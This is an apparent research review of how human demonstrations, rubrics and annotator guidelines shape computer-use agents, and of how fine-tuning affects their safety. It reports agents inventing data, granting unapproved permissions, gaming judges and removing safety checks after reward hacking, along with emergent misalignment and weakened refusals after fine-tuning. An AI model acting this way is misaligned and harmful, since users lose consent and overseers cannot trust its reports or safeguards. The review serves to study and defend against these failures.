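Models can write rubrics far more cheaply than people can, but human-written rubrics have mostly done better in experiments. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people used rubrics to choose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. When Gemini judged, it was right 83% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 54% with the model-written ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the model-written rubrics were of little use to the people or Gemini.

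Rezaei and colleagues, most of them at the vendor Scale AI, compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained a small language model on the same questions with each kind. The table gives the model's scores on new questions.

| Rubrics used in training | General questions | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 55.4 | 33.6 |
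| Written by o3-mini | 58.8 | 37.1 |
| Written by people | 61.0 | 39.2 |
| Written by people, with a model adding criteria during training | 63.2 | 41.5 |

The model-written rubrics produced about 60% of the improvement that the human ones did. The test may exaggerate the difference, because its scores also depend on human-written rubrics, which probably resemble the human ones used in training. On GPQA, a separate science test, the model trained with o3-mini's rubrics scored slightly higher than the one trained with human rubrics, at 36.6% against 36.2%. Newer models may write better rubrics than o3-mini.

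The best results came from combining the human rubric with criteria that o3-mini added during training, when it compared pairs of answers and found differences the rubric didn't cover. Experts can't foresee every trick a model will learn, such as praising its own advice as "the most relevant", which often fools model judges.

When models write rubrics, they tend to miss specialised or specific requirements. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that their rubrics captured the general intent of medical questions but left out detailed clinical criteria. Training a model to write rubrics doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), reinforcement learning caused a rubric-writing model to drop explicit requirements, such as answering entirely in Spanish, in favour of general qualities such as accuracy. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that model-written rubrics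 agreed better with human preferences when the model had a reference answer to work from. An expert might therefore contribute by solving the task and letting a model draft the criteria from that solution.

Criteria written by models sometimes work better than criteria written by people. In *Writer-R1* (2026), feedback based on human criteria raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's writing score to 0.838, while feedback based on criteria from two model rubric writers raised it to 0.849 and 0.864. Human criteria worked best for another model, LongCat-Flash-Chat. A model judge gave these scores, and the experiment tested revision, not training. The vendor Handshake AI has also automated rubric writing. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with its generated rubrics gave a 4.5% better result on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than training with rubrics from the strongest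 competing generator. Both methods in that comparison were automated, so it does not show whether generated rubrics are better than human ones.

There is less evidence for agents. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 agent tasks on a five-point scale. Expert-designed rubrics averaged 4.6 for relevance and 4.5 for completeness, compared with 4.3 and 4.1 for generated ones. The generated rubrics sometimes left out practical problems, such as limits on how often an agent may use a website. In *RUBAS* (2026), human revision generally made rubrics for safe agent behaviour more demanding.

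Model-written programs can make the opposite error and reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues had a model write graders for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Graders made with their own method rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The best results came from adding the method to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Those graders rejected every attempt that did nothing and accepted 52% of the reference solutions. In training, such graders would often penalise an agent for a correct solution.

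Mehta and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that expert rubrics can train an agent. After training in the CoreCraft environment, the open model GLM 4.6 completed 36.8% of new tasks there, up from 25.4%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside benchmarks. But the researchers didn't train the same agent on the same tasks with model-written rubrics, so the gain could come largely from practice in a realistic environment, regardless of who wrote the rubrics.

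## How do annotators' habits and instructions show up in the agent?

An agent's training data depends on who chooses the tasks, who writes the guidelines, how each annotator works, and which recordings the reviewers keep. The agent's habits can come from any of these, or from the model as it was before this training, so their source is hard to trace.

### A scrolling habit that disappeared

Many web pages contain a panel with its own scroll bar, such as a list of filters beside the search results. To reach filters further down, a person puts the pointer over the panel and scrolls. The human recordings that Gupta and colleagues collected include this action, but in their synthetic data the automated agent scrolled only the whole page.

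A model trained on the human recordings alone scrolled both the page and the panel. When Gupta and colleagues trained the model on recordings from both people and the automated agent, it almost always scrolled the page, even where it needed to scroll the panel. They give no counts for this. They suspect that people and the automated agent work so differently that the model has trouble learning from both.

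Human recordings made up 21% of the trajectories in the combined set, so a faithful imitator would still have scrolled inside panels now and then. The way the agent picks its actions may explain why it hardly ever did. Its default settings include a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely actions likelier still. Suppose the model gives page scrolling a probability of 75% and panel scrolling 25%. The temperature setting changes these to

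0.75^(1/0.7) : 0.25^(1/0.7) ≈ 83% : 17%

The agent then considers only the most probable options that together reach 80%. Page scrolling exceeds 80% by itself, so the agent never scrolls the panel. With two possible actions, these settings eliminate the less likely one if its original probability is below about 27%. This is only a possible explanation, because the agent writes a thought before each action, and that thought may already have determined the action.

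Some habits come from the recording software instead of the annotators. Nakano and colleagues let WebGPT scroll by up to three positions at once, but let their contractors scroll only one at a time, as people are used to doing. The software then merged repeated scrolls into larger ones, so the model learned an action that no contractor had performed.

### Which tasks someone chose

According to *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), the goals in the Android in the Wild dataset came from crowdworkers, the researchers, prompts written by language models, and technical documentation. Web shopping is one of the dataset's four groups of multi-step tasks, and Sun and colleagues note that a large portion of the goals concern shopping apps. The totals in *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) work out at about 24 recordings per goal. Someone whose first idea for a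 goal is to search for headphones may therefore add about two dozen examples of search boxes and product lists to the data.

For DigiData, Sun and colleagues had a small group of trained annotators go through each app's screens and menus and write goals to cover all the features they found. This produced 318 goals per app, compared with 85 in Android in the Wild. It also leads to goals that few people would think of, such as turning off "stable volume" on YouTube, which is in the accompanying benchmark.

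Listing features introduces its own bias, since an obscure setting can get as much attention as the search box. DigiData also covers only 26 apps. AndroidControl has 17 goals per app but covers 833 apps, and its goals are almost as varied as DigiData's by Sun and colleagues' own measure. The average distance between two goals, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.45 in DigiData, 0.43 in AndroidControl and 0.35 in Android in the Wild.

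The choice of apps affects what the agent can do. Sun and colleagues tested agents on apps in DigiData, on other apps of the same types, and on apps of types that DigiData leaves out.

| Agent | Apps in DigiData | Other apps of the same types | Other types of app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 33.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.9% | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Trained on DigiData, actions only | 45.2% | 44.4% | 26.5% |
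| Trained on DigiData, with written reasoning | 51.0% | 42.6% | 36.7% |

Both agents trained on DigiData did much worse on the last group of goals. Those goals weren't simply harder, because the first two agents, which had no DigiData training, did about as well on them as on the first group. Training on more of DigiData improved results on the first two groups but not on the third. Judging from the percentages, the last group had only 49 goals, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The training mixture also included Android in the Wild and AndroidControl, which may contain some of the supposedly new apps.

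This test shows that coverage matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having too many shopping tasks in the training data. An agent trained on that data might use the search box in apps where a menu would be quicker, or it might just be good at shopping tasks.

The operating system used for the recordings has a similar effect. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu. Agents trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on WindowsAgentArena and on held-out AgentNet tasks from those two systems. The gap was smaller on WindowsAgentArena, which includes several programs that also appear in OSWorld. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of a program partly carries over between systems even when the menus look different.

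Task writers also decide what an agent never practises. When Gupta and colleagues had language models write tasks for their human workers, they told the models to avoid logins, personal details, file uploads and PDFs. These rules are sensible for paid workers on live websites, but they leave an agent with few examples of what to do when a site requires a login. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their templates and prompts contain biases, which probably differ from those of the benchmarks, so they generated extra tasks modelled on two of the benchmarks. This brings the data closer to what the benchmarks' makers had in mind, which may not be what users want.

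### What the guidelines required

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the budget to Sam", and the address book contains Sam Ortiz and Sam Reid. Four of the user's last five budget emails went to Ortiz. The guidelines could require annotators to guess, ask or stop.

| Instruction to annotators | How the recording ends | What an agent would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likelier meaning | the budget goes to Ortiz, and the annotator declares success | to send the file without mentioning the other Sam |
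| Ask the user | a message asks which Sam, and the annotator acts on the reply | to ask whenever two names match |
| Stop if the request is unclear | the annotator declares failure, with nothing sent | to give up on requests that one question would settle |

None of these rules suits every request. If the past emails are a good guide, guessing is wrong 20% of the time. If a misdirected budget takes ten minutes to sort out, a guess wastes two minutes of the user's time on average, while answering a question might take half a minute, so the agent should ask. If the choice is between two folders and a mistake takes one minute to fix, a guess wastes only 12 seconds on average, so the agent should guess. An agent could learn this distinction from annotators who considered the consequences of a mistake, provided the recordings include both kinds of case. If the guidelines don't mention ambiguity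 and annotators each follow their own rule, the agent learns a mixture of rules that may have little to do with those consequences.

Often the list of permitted actions, rather than any guideline, determines whether an agent can ask the user a question. AgentNet's annotators could declare success or failure, and DigiData's could mark a goal as complete or impossible, but neither list includes an action for asking the user anything. WebGPT could skip a question as nonsense or controversial, but it couldn't ask what the question meant. Annotators who invent their own tasks, as AgentNet's did, have no reason to ask anyway, because they already know what they mean.

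Later processing can make instructions more or less ambiguous. A model makes AgentNet's vague instructions more precise, so the trained agent sees fewer unclear requests. Gupta and colleagues instead turn detailed steps into short requests, such as the one for Lavazza coffee. The recording still shows the worker opening one particular product, so the agent is trained to fill in the missing details without asking. They still find that their agent works best with specific instructions and may do worse as requests become more ambiguous.

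Guidelines for raters can favour guessing too. Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors to compare WebGPT's answers with answers from Reddit, and told them to assume the most likely reading of an ambiguous question. The researchers used these ratings only to evaluate the model, but training on similar ratings would reward an agent for committing to one reading. In the main comparison work, contractors could at first flag a question that made no sense or that nobody should answer. The researchers removed this option towards the end because they felt that contractors were overusing it.

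There is less evidence about how finished agents ask, confirm and stop, and it rarely links their behaviour to a guideline. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave the same 16 office tasks to four agent systems. Manus checked with the user 12.5 to 37.5 percentage points more often than the others, which would be two to six more of the 16 tasks. Manus and one of the others, a version of the coding agent OpenHands, both used Anthropic's Claude models, so the difference may come from the instructions and software that Manus's developers built around the model rather than from annotators' work.

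Sun and colleagues had people watch their phone agents and stop any unsafe action. The watchers stepped in on about 0.5% of attempts, mostly because the agent was granting an app permissions that the user hadn't approved. Annotators may have contributed to this habit. Someone recording a task on a test phone has every reason to tap "Allow" and continue, and the recording doesn't show that the phone holds nothing private.

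Wang and colleagues checked whether agents chose the right next action at each step of 100 held-out AgentNet tasks. An agent gets credit for stopping only if it declares the task finished at exactly the right step.

| Agent | Mouse actions | Keyboard actions | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, before training on AgentNet | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B, the same model after training | 81.9% | 66.1% | 55.7% |
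| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 71.7% | 57.3% | 80.0% |

OpenCUA-32B was better than OpenAI's agent at choosing the same clicks and keystrokes as the annotators but much worse at recognising when the task was finished. One likely reason is that a recording contains many clicks but only one final step, so stopping has little weight in the training loss.

OpenCUA-32B evidently learned to finish short tasks, although AgentNet's rule that tasks should have more than 15 steps could also have taught it to carry on too long. Its successful runs on OSWorld averaged 7 steps with a limit of 15, and 11 steps with a limit of 50. Perhaps it learned this because reviewers were required to reject only recordings with fewer than five steps.

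### How individuals worked

Supervised fine-tuning normally gives the model no information about who made a recording. If it imitates perfectly, the probability that it takes action a on screen s is a weighted average of the annotators' own habits:

p(a | s) = Σ_i w_i(s) × p_i(a | s)

Here p_i(a | s) is how often annotator i takes that action on such a screen, and w_i(s) is that annotator's share of the training examples for such screens. The agent can therefore learn a habit that many annotators share, or one held by a single annotator who supplied most of the examples.

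Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors provided about half of its data, roughly 10% each, while the other 51 averaged about 1%. These figures cover demonstrations and comparisons together, so the top five's share of the demonstrations alone may differ. This concentration matters because the contractors' tastes differed. When two of them compared the same pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time, with a tie counted as half agreement with either answer. In a survey, Nakano and colleagues asked the contractors who had done at least 32 tasks what shortcuts they had found. Such a survey is an easy way to discover a habit before it affects much of a dataset.

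Some annotators also recorded more of AgentNet than others, and individuals may have even more influence within a single program, because annotators chose applications they knew and few people know specialised software. If one person recorded most of the Photoshop tasks, that person's w_i is close to 1 on Photoshop's screens, and the agent learns their way of using Photoshop.

When annotators' habits differ, the agent may switch between them. Asked to reopen a closed browser tab, one OpenCUA agent sometimes used the keyboard shortcut and sometimes the history menu. Wang and colleagues list such switches among the reasons the agent's results vary from run to run.

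They also counted how people worked on each operating system.

| Share of all recorded actions | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 4.5% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Key combinations | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Right-clicks | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Typing text | 7.9% | 7.7% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the scrolling on macOS to trackpads and the typing on Ubuntu to its users' preference for the terminal. They also associate right-clicking with Windows, but their figures show more than twice as much on Ubuntu. Moonshot AI organised the Ubuntu recordings separately, so the differences between systems may also reflect different people, tasks and instructions. To find out whether the agents inherited these habits, a developer would have to count the agents' actions in the same way.

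Finished agents don't always work as people do. Wang, Shao and colleagues hired three freelancers for each of their 16 tasks and recorded them alongside the four agent systems. People used Excel, PowerPoint and other visual programs, whereas the agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos. A language model grouped everyone's actions into larger steps, such as cleaning the data or making the slides. People and agents shared 83% of these steps, about the same as the 84% agreement among people who worked without AI, but the steps were too broad to show differences in method. When the researchers compared finer steps, the agents matched 34.9% of those that people had done with code and 7.1% of those they had done without it.

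Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that models are better at editing code than at working with images. This is a reason to expect less influence from annotators, because a model's existing preference may survive training on recordings of people clicking through menus. The study can't measure that influence, because it compares commercial models whose developers keep their training data private with freelancers who, as far as anyone knows, had no part in producing that data.

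The freelancers could use any tools, and 24.5% of their workflows involved AI. Those who used AI for a single step worked much like people who didn't use it, and their workflows agreed 76.8% with those people's. Those who handed over the whole task spent their time reviewing and debugging instead, and agreement fell to 40.3%. If these had been training recordings, a rule on whether annotators may use AI would have changed the data more than most differences in personal style.

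It is easier to see an agent copy a person's method when the demonstration is in its prompt. In one task, an agent had to enter figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers. After the researchers gave it a description of how a person had done the job, it opened the bills one at a time, extracted the figures and completed the task correctly. A human workflow didn't help with another task, in which the agent couldn't navigate the folders. It probably had the right steps but lacked the skill to carry them out.

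To isolate the effect of individual annotators, researchers would need to have several people perform the same tasks and train a separate agent on each person's recordings. Mandlekar and colleagues' robot experiments came close to this design by comparing operators of different skill. Gupta and colleagues' matched web test also held the instructions fixed, but it compared people as a group with an automated agent. Android in the Wild and DigiData already contain many recordings of each goal, so a developer who knows which annotator made each recording could run the comparison without collecting new data.

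### What reviewers let through

Reviewers can change how common a habit is by rejecting recordings that contain it. If they reject a share r of all recordings, a habit that appeared in a share h of them will appear in the remaining ones at a rate between

(h − r) / (1 − r) and h / (1 − r)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. DigiData's filter removed 5.3% of recordings, so a habit found in 20% of them would end up in between 15.5% and 21.1%. In *AGENTHORIZON*, where reviewers dropped 38%, the same habit could vanish or rise to 32%. A lenient review therefore can't do much to common habits by rejection alone. It can do more through feedback, since annotators who learn what passes will change how they work.

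The definition of success can matter more than the number of rejections. When DigiData's judge accepts a failed attempt to buy an out-of-stock product, the agent learns to report success if the annotator marked the goal as complete in the last step, and to report the problem if the annotator marked it as impossible.

Filters that work step by step can remove useful habits as well as bad ones. Wang, Shao and colleagues noticed that proficient workers often pause to check their work, for example by opening a file to make sure that an image is valid. If the file is fine, the check changes nothing, so a filter could easily wrongly label it redundant. AgentNet's reflector excludes redundant steps from the loss, and an agent trained on its output could learn to skip such checks. Wang, Shao and colleagues also found that most of the agent systems checked their output files after creating them, so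 agents can acquire this habit in other ways too.

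## Can fine-tuning on well-meant human work make an agent less safe?

A demonstration normally shows someone completing a task. Sun and colleagues told DigiData's online annotators to carry out each goal "as directly as possible" and to report a failure only if the task was impossible. Such recordings contain few examples of a person refusing a request, pausing before a risky step or asking permission. Developers usually build agents from language models already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on completed tasks can weaken the effect of that training.

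Fine-tuning can make an agent less safe even if nobody in the recordings does anything harmful. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) suggest that the first few words of a response help explain why. In their web tests, every refusal by the model Llama-3.1-8B began with "I cannot". Steps in a demonstration begin with a thought or an action instead, so training on them makes those openings more likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for every request, it can also begin its responses to harmful requests this way, even if no such requests appeared in the training data.

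Annotators who correct a running agent could also make it less safe when they override a needless refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines the conditions under which training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones.

### Harmless data and harmful requests

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmless web tasks, and the same three plus GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless coding tasks. They don't present the training data as recordings of people, so the study tests the effect of the examples' content rather than of who made them. On new web tasks, fine-tuning raised Llama's success rate from 2.4% to 22.4%, GLM-4-9B's from 5.5% to 17.0% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 3.0% to 7.3%.

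The researchers then gave the web agents 63 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods, on simulated websites. The reported percentages match the counts below if no run counts as both completed and refused.

| Model | Completed, before and after | Refused, before and after | Neither, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 | 28 → 19 |
| GLM-4-9B | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 | 44 → 26 |
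| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 | 52 → 19 |

Only Llama refused less often after training. The other two models refused slightly more often, but completed many more harmful tasks because they had become better at using websites. That is still a safety problem, since a more capable agent needs stronger safeguards.

The coding results are clearer, because refusals of harmful tasks fell in all five models.

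| Model | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

The exact size of the web effect is uncertain because the web agents' prompt included an instruction to try not to reject the user's demands, which must have discouraged refusals before and after training. In another test in the paper, the fine-tuned Llama agent completed 48 of the 63 harmful tasks and refused none. Hahm and colleagues also didn't train the same models on an equal amount of ordinary chat, so the study doesn't show that agent data is worse than other harmless data.

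Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 models fine-tuned on harmless datasets. A simple classifier applied to each model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even in models that complied with most of the harmful ones. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave a model able to recognise harmful requests but less likely to refuse them.

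Hahm and colleagues tried to restore this connection without retraining. They first made the Llama web agent begin every response with "I can't". It refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their full method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better opening. GPT-4o proposes candidates, the researchers score each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks, and the best candidates guide the next round of proposals.

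On average, the chosen openings raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in coding, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points. Some individual results were weak. For example, the Llama coding agent with PING refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks. The search also used tasks from the same collections as the final test, so PING may work less well against unfamiliar kinds of harm.

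### Training on bad work

Some demonstrations are bad examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for these, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that secure answers to the same requests didn't have this effect, and that insecure answers didn't either, at least in the original tests, when the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

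*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, from law to car maintenance. After GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about cars, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The researchers argue that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones, which also brings out their other behaviour.

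The share of bad data needed to make a model less safe depends on the data and the test. In sets of 6,000 examples, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the set. Internal activity linked to a malicious character had already risen with 5% bad data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that safety and technical performance both dropped sharply with 10% incorrect data.

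Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the model was told to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples, the rate was 22.3%. Some misalignment appeared under this instruction even with 5% insecure code.

Examples of cheating seem to have narrower effects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming answers that passed tests by editing them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Compared with a model trained on honest solutions, however, it more often:

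- gave confident answers that would have required a tool it didn't have
- invented facts about events after its training data ended
- removed safety checks that stood in the way of its objective.

A version of o3-mini that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning showed the first and third changes but not the second. An agent that learns to exploit a loophole in a grader could therefore change in other ways too. The risk of general misalignment remains open, because *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites other research in which this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, did lead to it.

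### Are annotators' mistakes similar?

Annotators' mistakes can be as common as the bad data in these experiments, but they are a different kind of error. About 16% of the trajectories in Android in the Wild failed, which is above some of the thresholds. The experimenters had models write wrong answers on purpose, and a malicious author would explain the whole set well. An annotator who swaps a table's rows and columns has made a slip, and most of the other steps in the recording are correct.

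Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also tested the effect of training on mistakes that people had made naturally. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from public software, poor answers to mathematics questions, and flawed questions and answers on other subjects. The resulting models were only slightly more misaligned than models trained on good human data, and not consistently. Misaligned answers appeared mainly in models that had also become incoherent, which happened with good human data too. When the researchers stopped training before a model became too incoherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned.

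When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human text, both incoherence and misalignment fell, so much of the trouble may come from the unfamiliar style of human writing rather than from its mistakes. This is reassuring about ordinary errors, but the datasets contained written answers and code, not trajectories. The researchers also don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment.

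Faked work is closer to the experiments on cheating. An annotator who makes a few random clicks and then declares success has recorded a false report, and an agent trained on it could learn to make false reports too. To test this, a developer could train one agent on faked recordings and another on recordings where the annotator failed and said so, then compare how truthfully they report their results on new tasks.

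### Permission dialogs

People watching Sun and colleagues' agents stopped about 0.5% of runs, mainly because the agents enabled permissions without the user's consent. The agents may have learned this from annotators who tap "Allow" on test phones. DigiData's instruction to work directly would encourage annotators to do this, but the link to the agents' behaviour is only a hypothesis.

The published figures can't confirm it. If each of the six agents in the main comparison attempted all 309 benchmark tasks once, 0.5% would be about nine runs. Sun and colleagues don't say which agents produced those runs, and two of the six, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, had no DigiData training. The guidelines on dangerous actions list purchases, messages and password changes but not permissions, so watchers may have applied different standards. The rate is also a share of all runs, most of which may never have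 reached a permission dialog.

General-purpose models have trouble with these dialogs too. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), researchers inserted permission requests into ordinary phone tasks. During a calendar task, GPT-5, Gemini and two other models granted a request 26 times out of 32 when it seemed to come from the calendar app, and never when the same request seemed to come from a music app. The paper suggests that models trained on human data might inherit people's habits with permissions, but its experiments don't trace the behaviour to any training data.

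DigiData could provide a better test. A developer could count how often its annotators accepted permission requests, then train one agent on all the recordings and another on the same recordings without the steps where an annotator accepted a request the task didn't need. If the habit comes from annotators, the second agent should grant fewer unnecessary permissions.

### Adding examples of caution

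The most direct remedy is to include the missing behaviour in the training data. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained a desktop agent on three kinds of machine-made trajectory: ordinary completed tasks, harmful requests that the agent refuses, and harmless tasks in which it avoids a hazard and carries on. For the last kind, software adds a danger to an existing task, such as a fake website or a file containing malicious instructions, and leaves the user's goal unchanged. The score for such a task is

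r = r_c × r_s

where r_c measures completion, and r_s is 1 if the agent never triggers the hazard and 0 if it does. The software checks for the hazard after every step, so an agent can't trigger it and then hide the evidence. Refusing a harmless task doesn't earn full marks either, because it lowers r_c.

Training only on completed tasks improved the agent's abilities but didn't make it reliably avoid harm. After supervised fine-tuning on completed tasks, refusals and trajectories that worked around a hazard, the agent completed 49.7% of OSWorld tasks and avoided harm in 66.3% of cases on OS-BLIND, a test that places harmless instructions in risky situations. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised task completion to 54.2%, while harm avoidance fell slightly to 64.3%, so the final agent still failed to avoid harm in more than a third of OS-BLIND cases. Most of the gain in avoiding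 harm came from the refusals, while the trajectories that worked around a hazard preserved more of the agent's usefulness.

Training on safety examples can also make an agent much worse at completing tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-4B's success rate on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17% after training on AgentAlign, a dataset that combines refusals with harmless tool-use tasks. AgentAlign's developers had reported little loss, but they tested on easier tasks. Including harmless tasks is evidently not enough to prevent the loss. Kang and colleagues' pairs may work better because the safe and risky versions share the same software and goal, so the agent has to respond to the hazard.

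There is less evidence for demonstrations of asking permission. Kang and colleagues mention an earlier method that trains agents to get the user's confirmation before sensitive actions, but that method uses structured tools rather than screens. A version based on human demonstrations would need an action for asking and guidelines on when to use it.

### Screening and general safety data

Removing bad examples is sensible, but a filter may not remove everything an agent can learn from them. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers prompted a model to behave badly and used it to produce synthetic trajectories. Agents trained on this data remained misaligned even after the researchers filtered out the harmful actions. The agents may have learned the tendency from the choice or order of tools in the remaining data, though the paper doesn't establish this. The result matters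 most for machine-made data, but a developer who finds one faked recording from an annotator might still want to check that person's other work.

Adding safety data from chat has mixed results. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing unrelated chat into harmful training data reduced misalignment only slightly. Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment remained after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, although it appeared in only 0.41% of answers to prompts that resembled the insecure code.

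The models in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) refused 44% to 76% of harmful chat requests but often failed to refuse the same requests when they had tools to carry them out. An agent may therefore need training examples of refusing to act, as well as chat examples of refusing to answer.

Developers can also train for less time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided much of the misalignment. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the training task. These results come from narrow, deliberately bad data, and early stopping may not preserve refusals when the data is harmless.

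### Testing again after fine-tuning

An agent may be less safe than the model it was fine-tuned from, so developers have to run safety tests after every round of fine-tuning. Standard test questions aren't enough, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass them and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. An agent's tests should therefore use the same prompt format, actions and applications as its training demonstrations. They should also count refusals separately from other failures, since an agent that fails a harmful task for lack of skill may complete it after the next round of training.

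Detecting rare behaviour takes many runs. An agent that oversteps in 0.5% of runs has about a 21% chance of getting through 309 tasks without an incident. Inserting permission requests into ordinary tasks, as the permission study did, gives the developer far more chances to observe the behaviour. Some of the requests should be ones the agent ought to grant, because in that study prompts that discouraged unnecessary permissions sometimes also made models refuse necessary ones.
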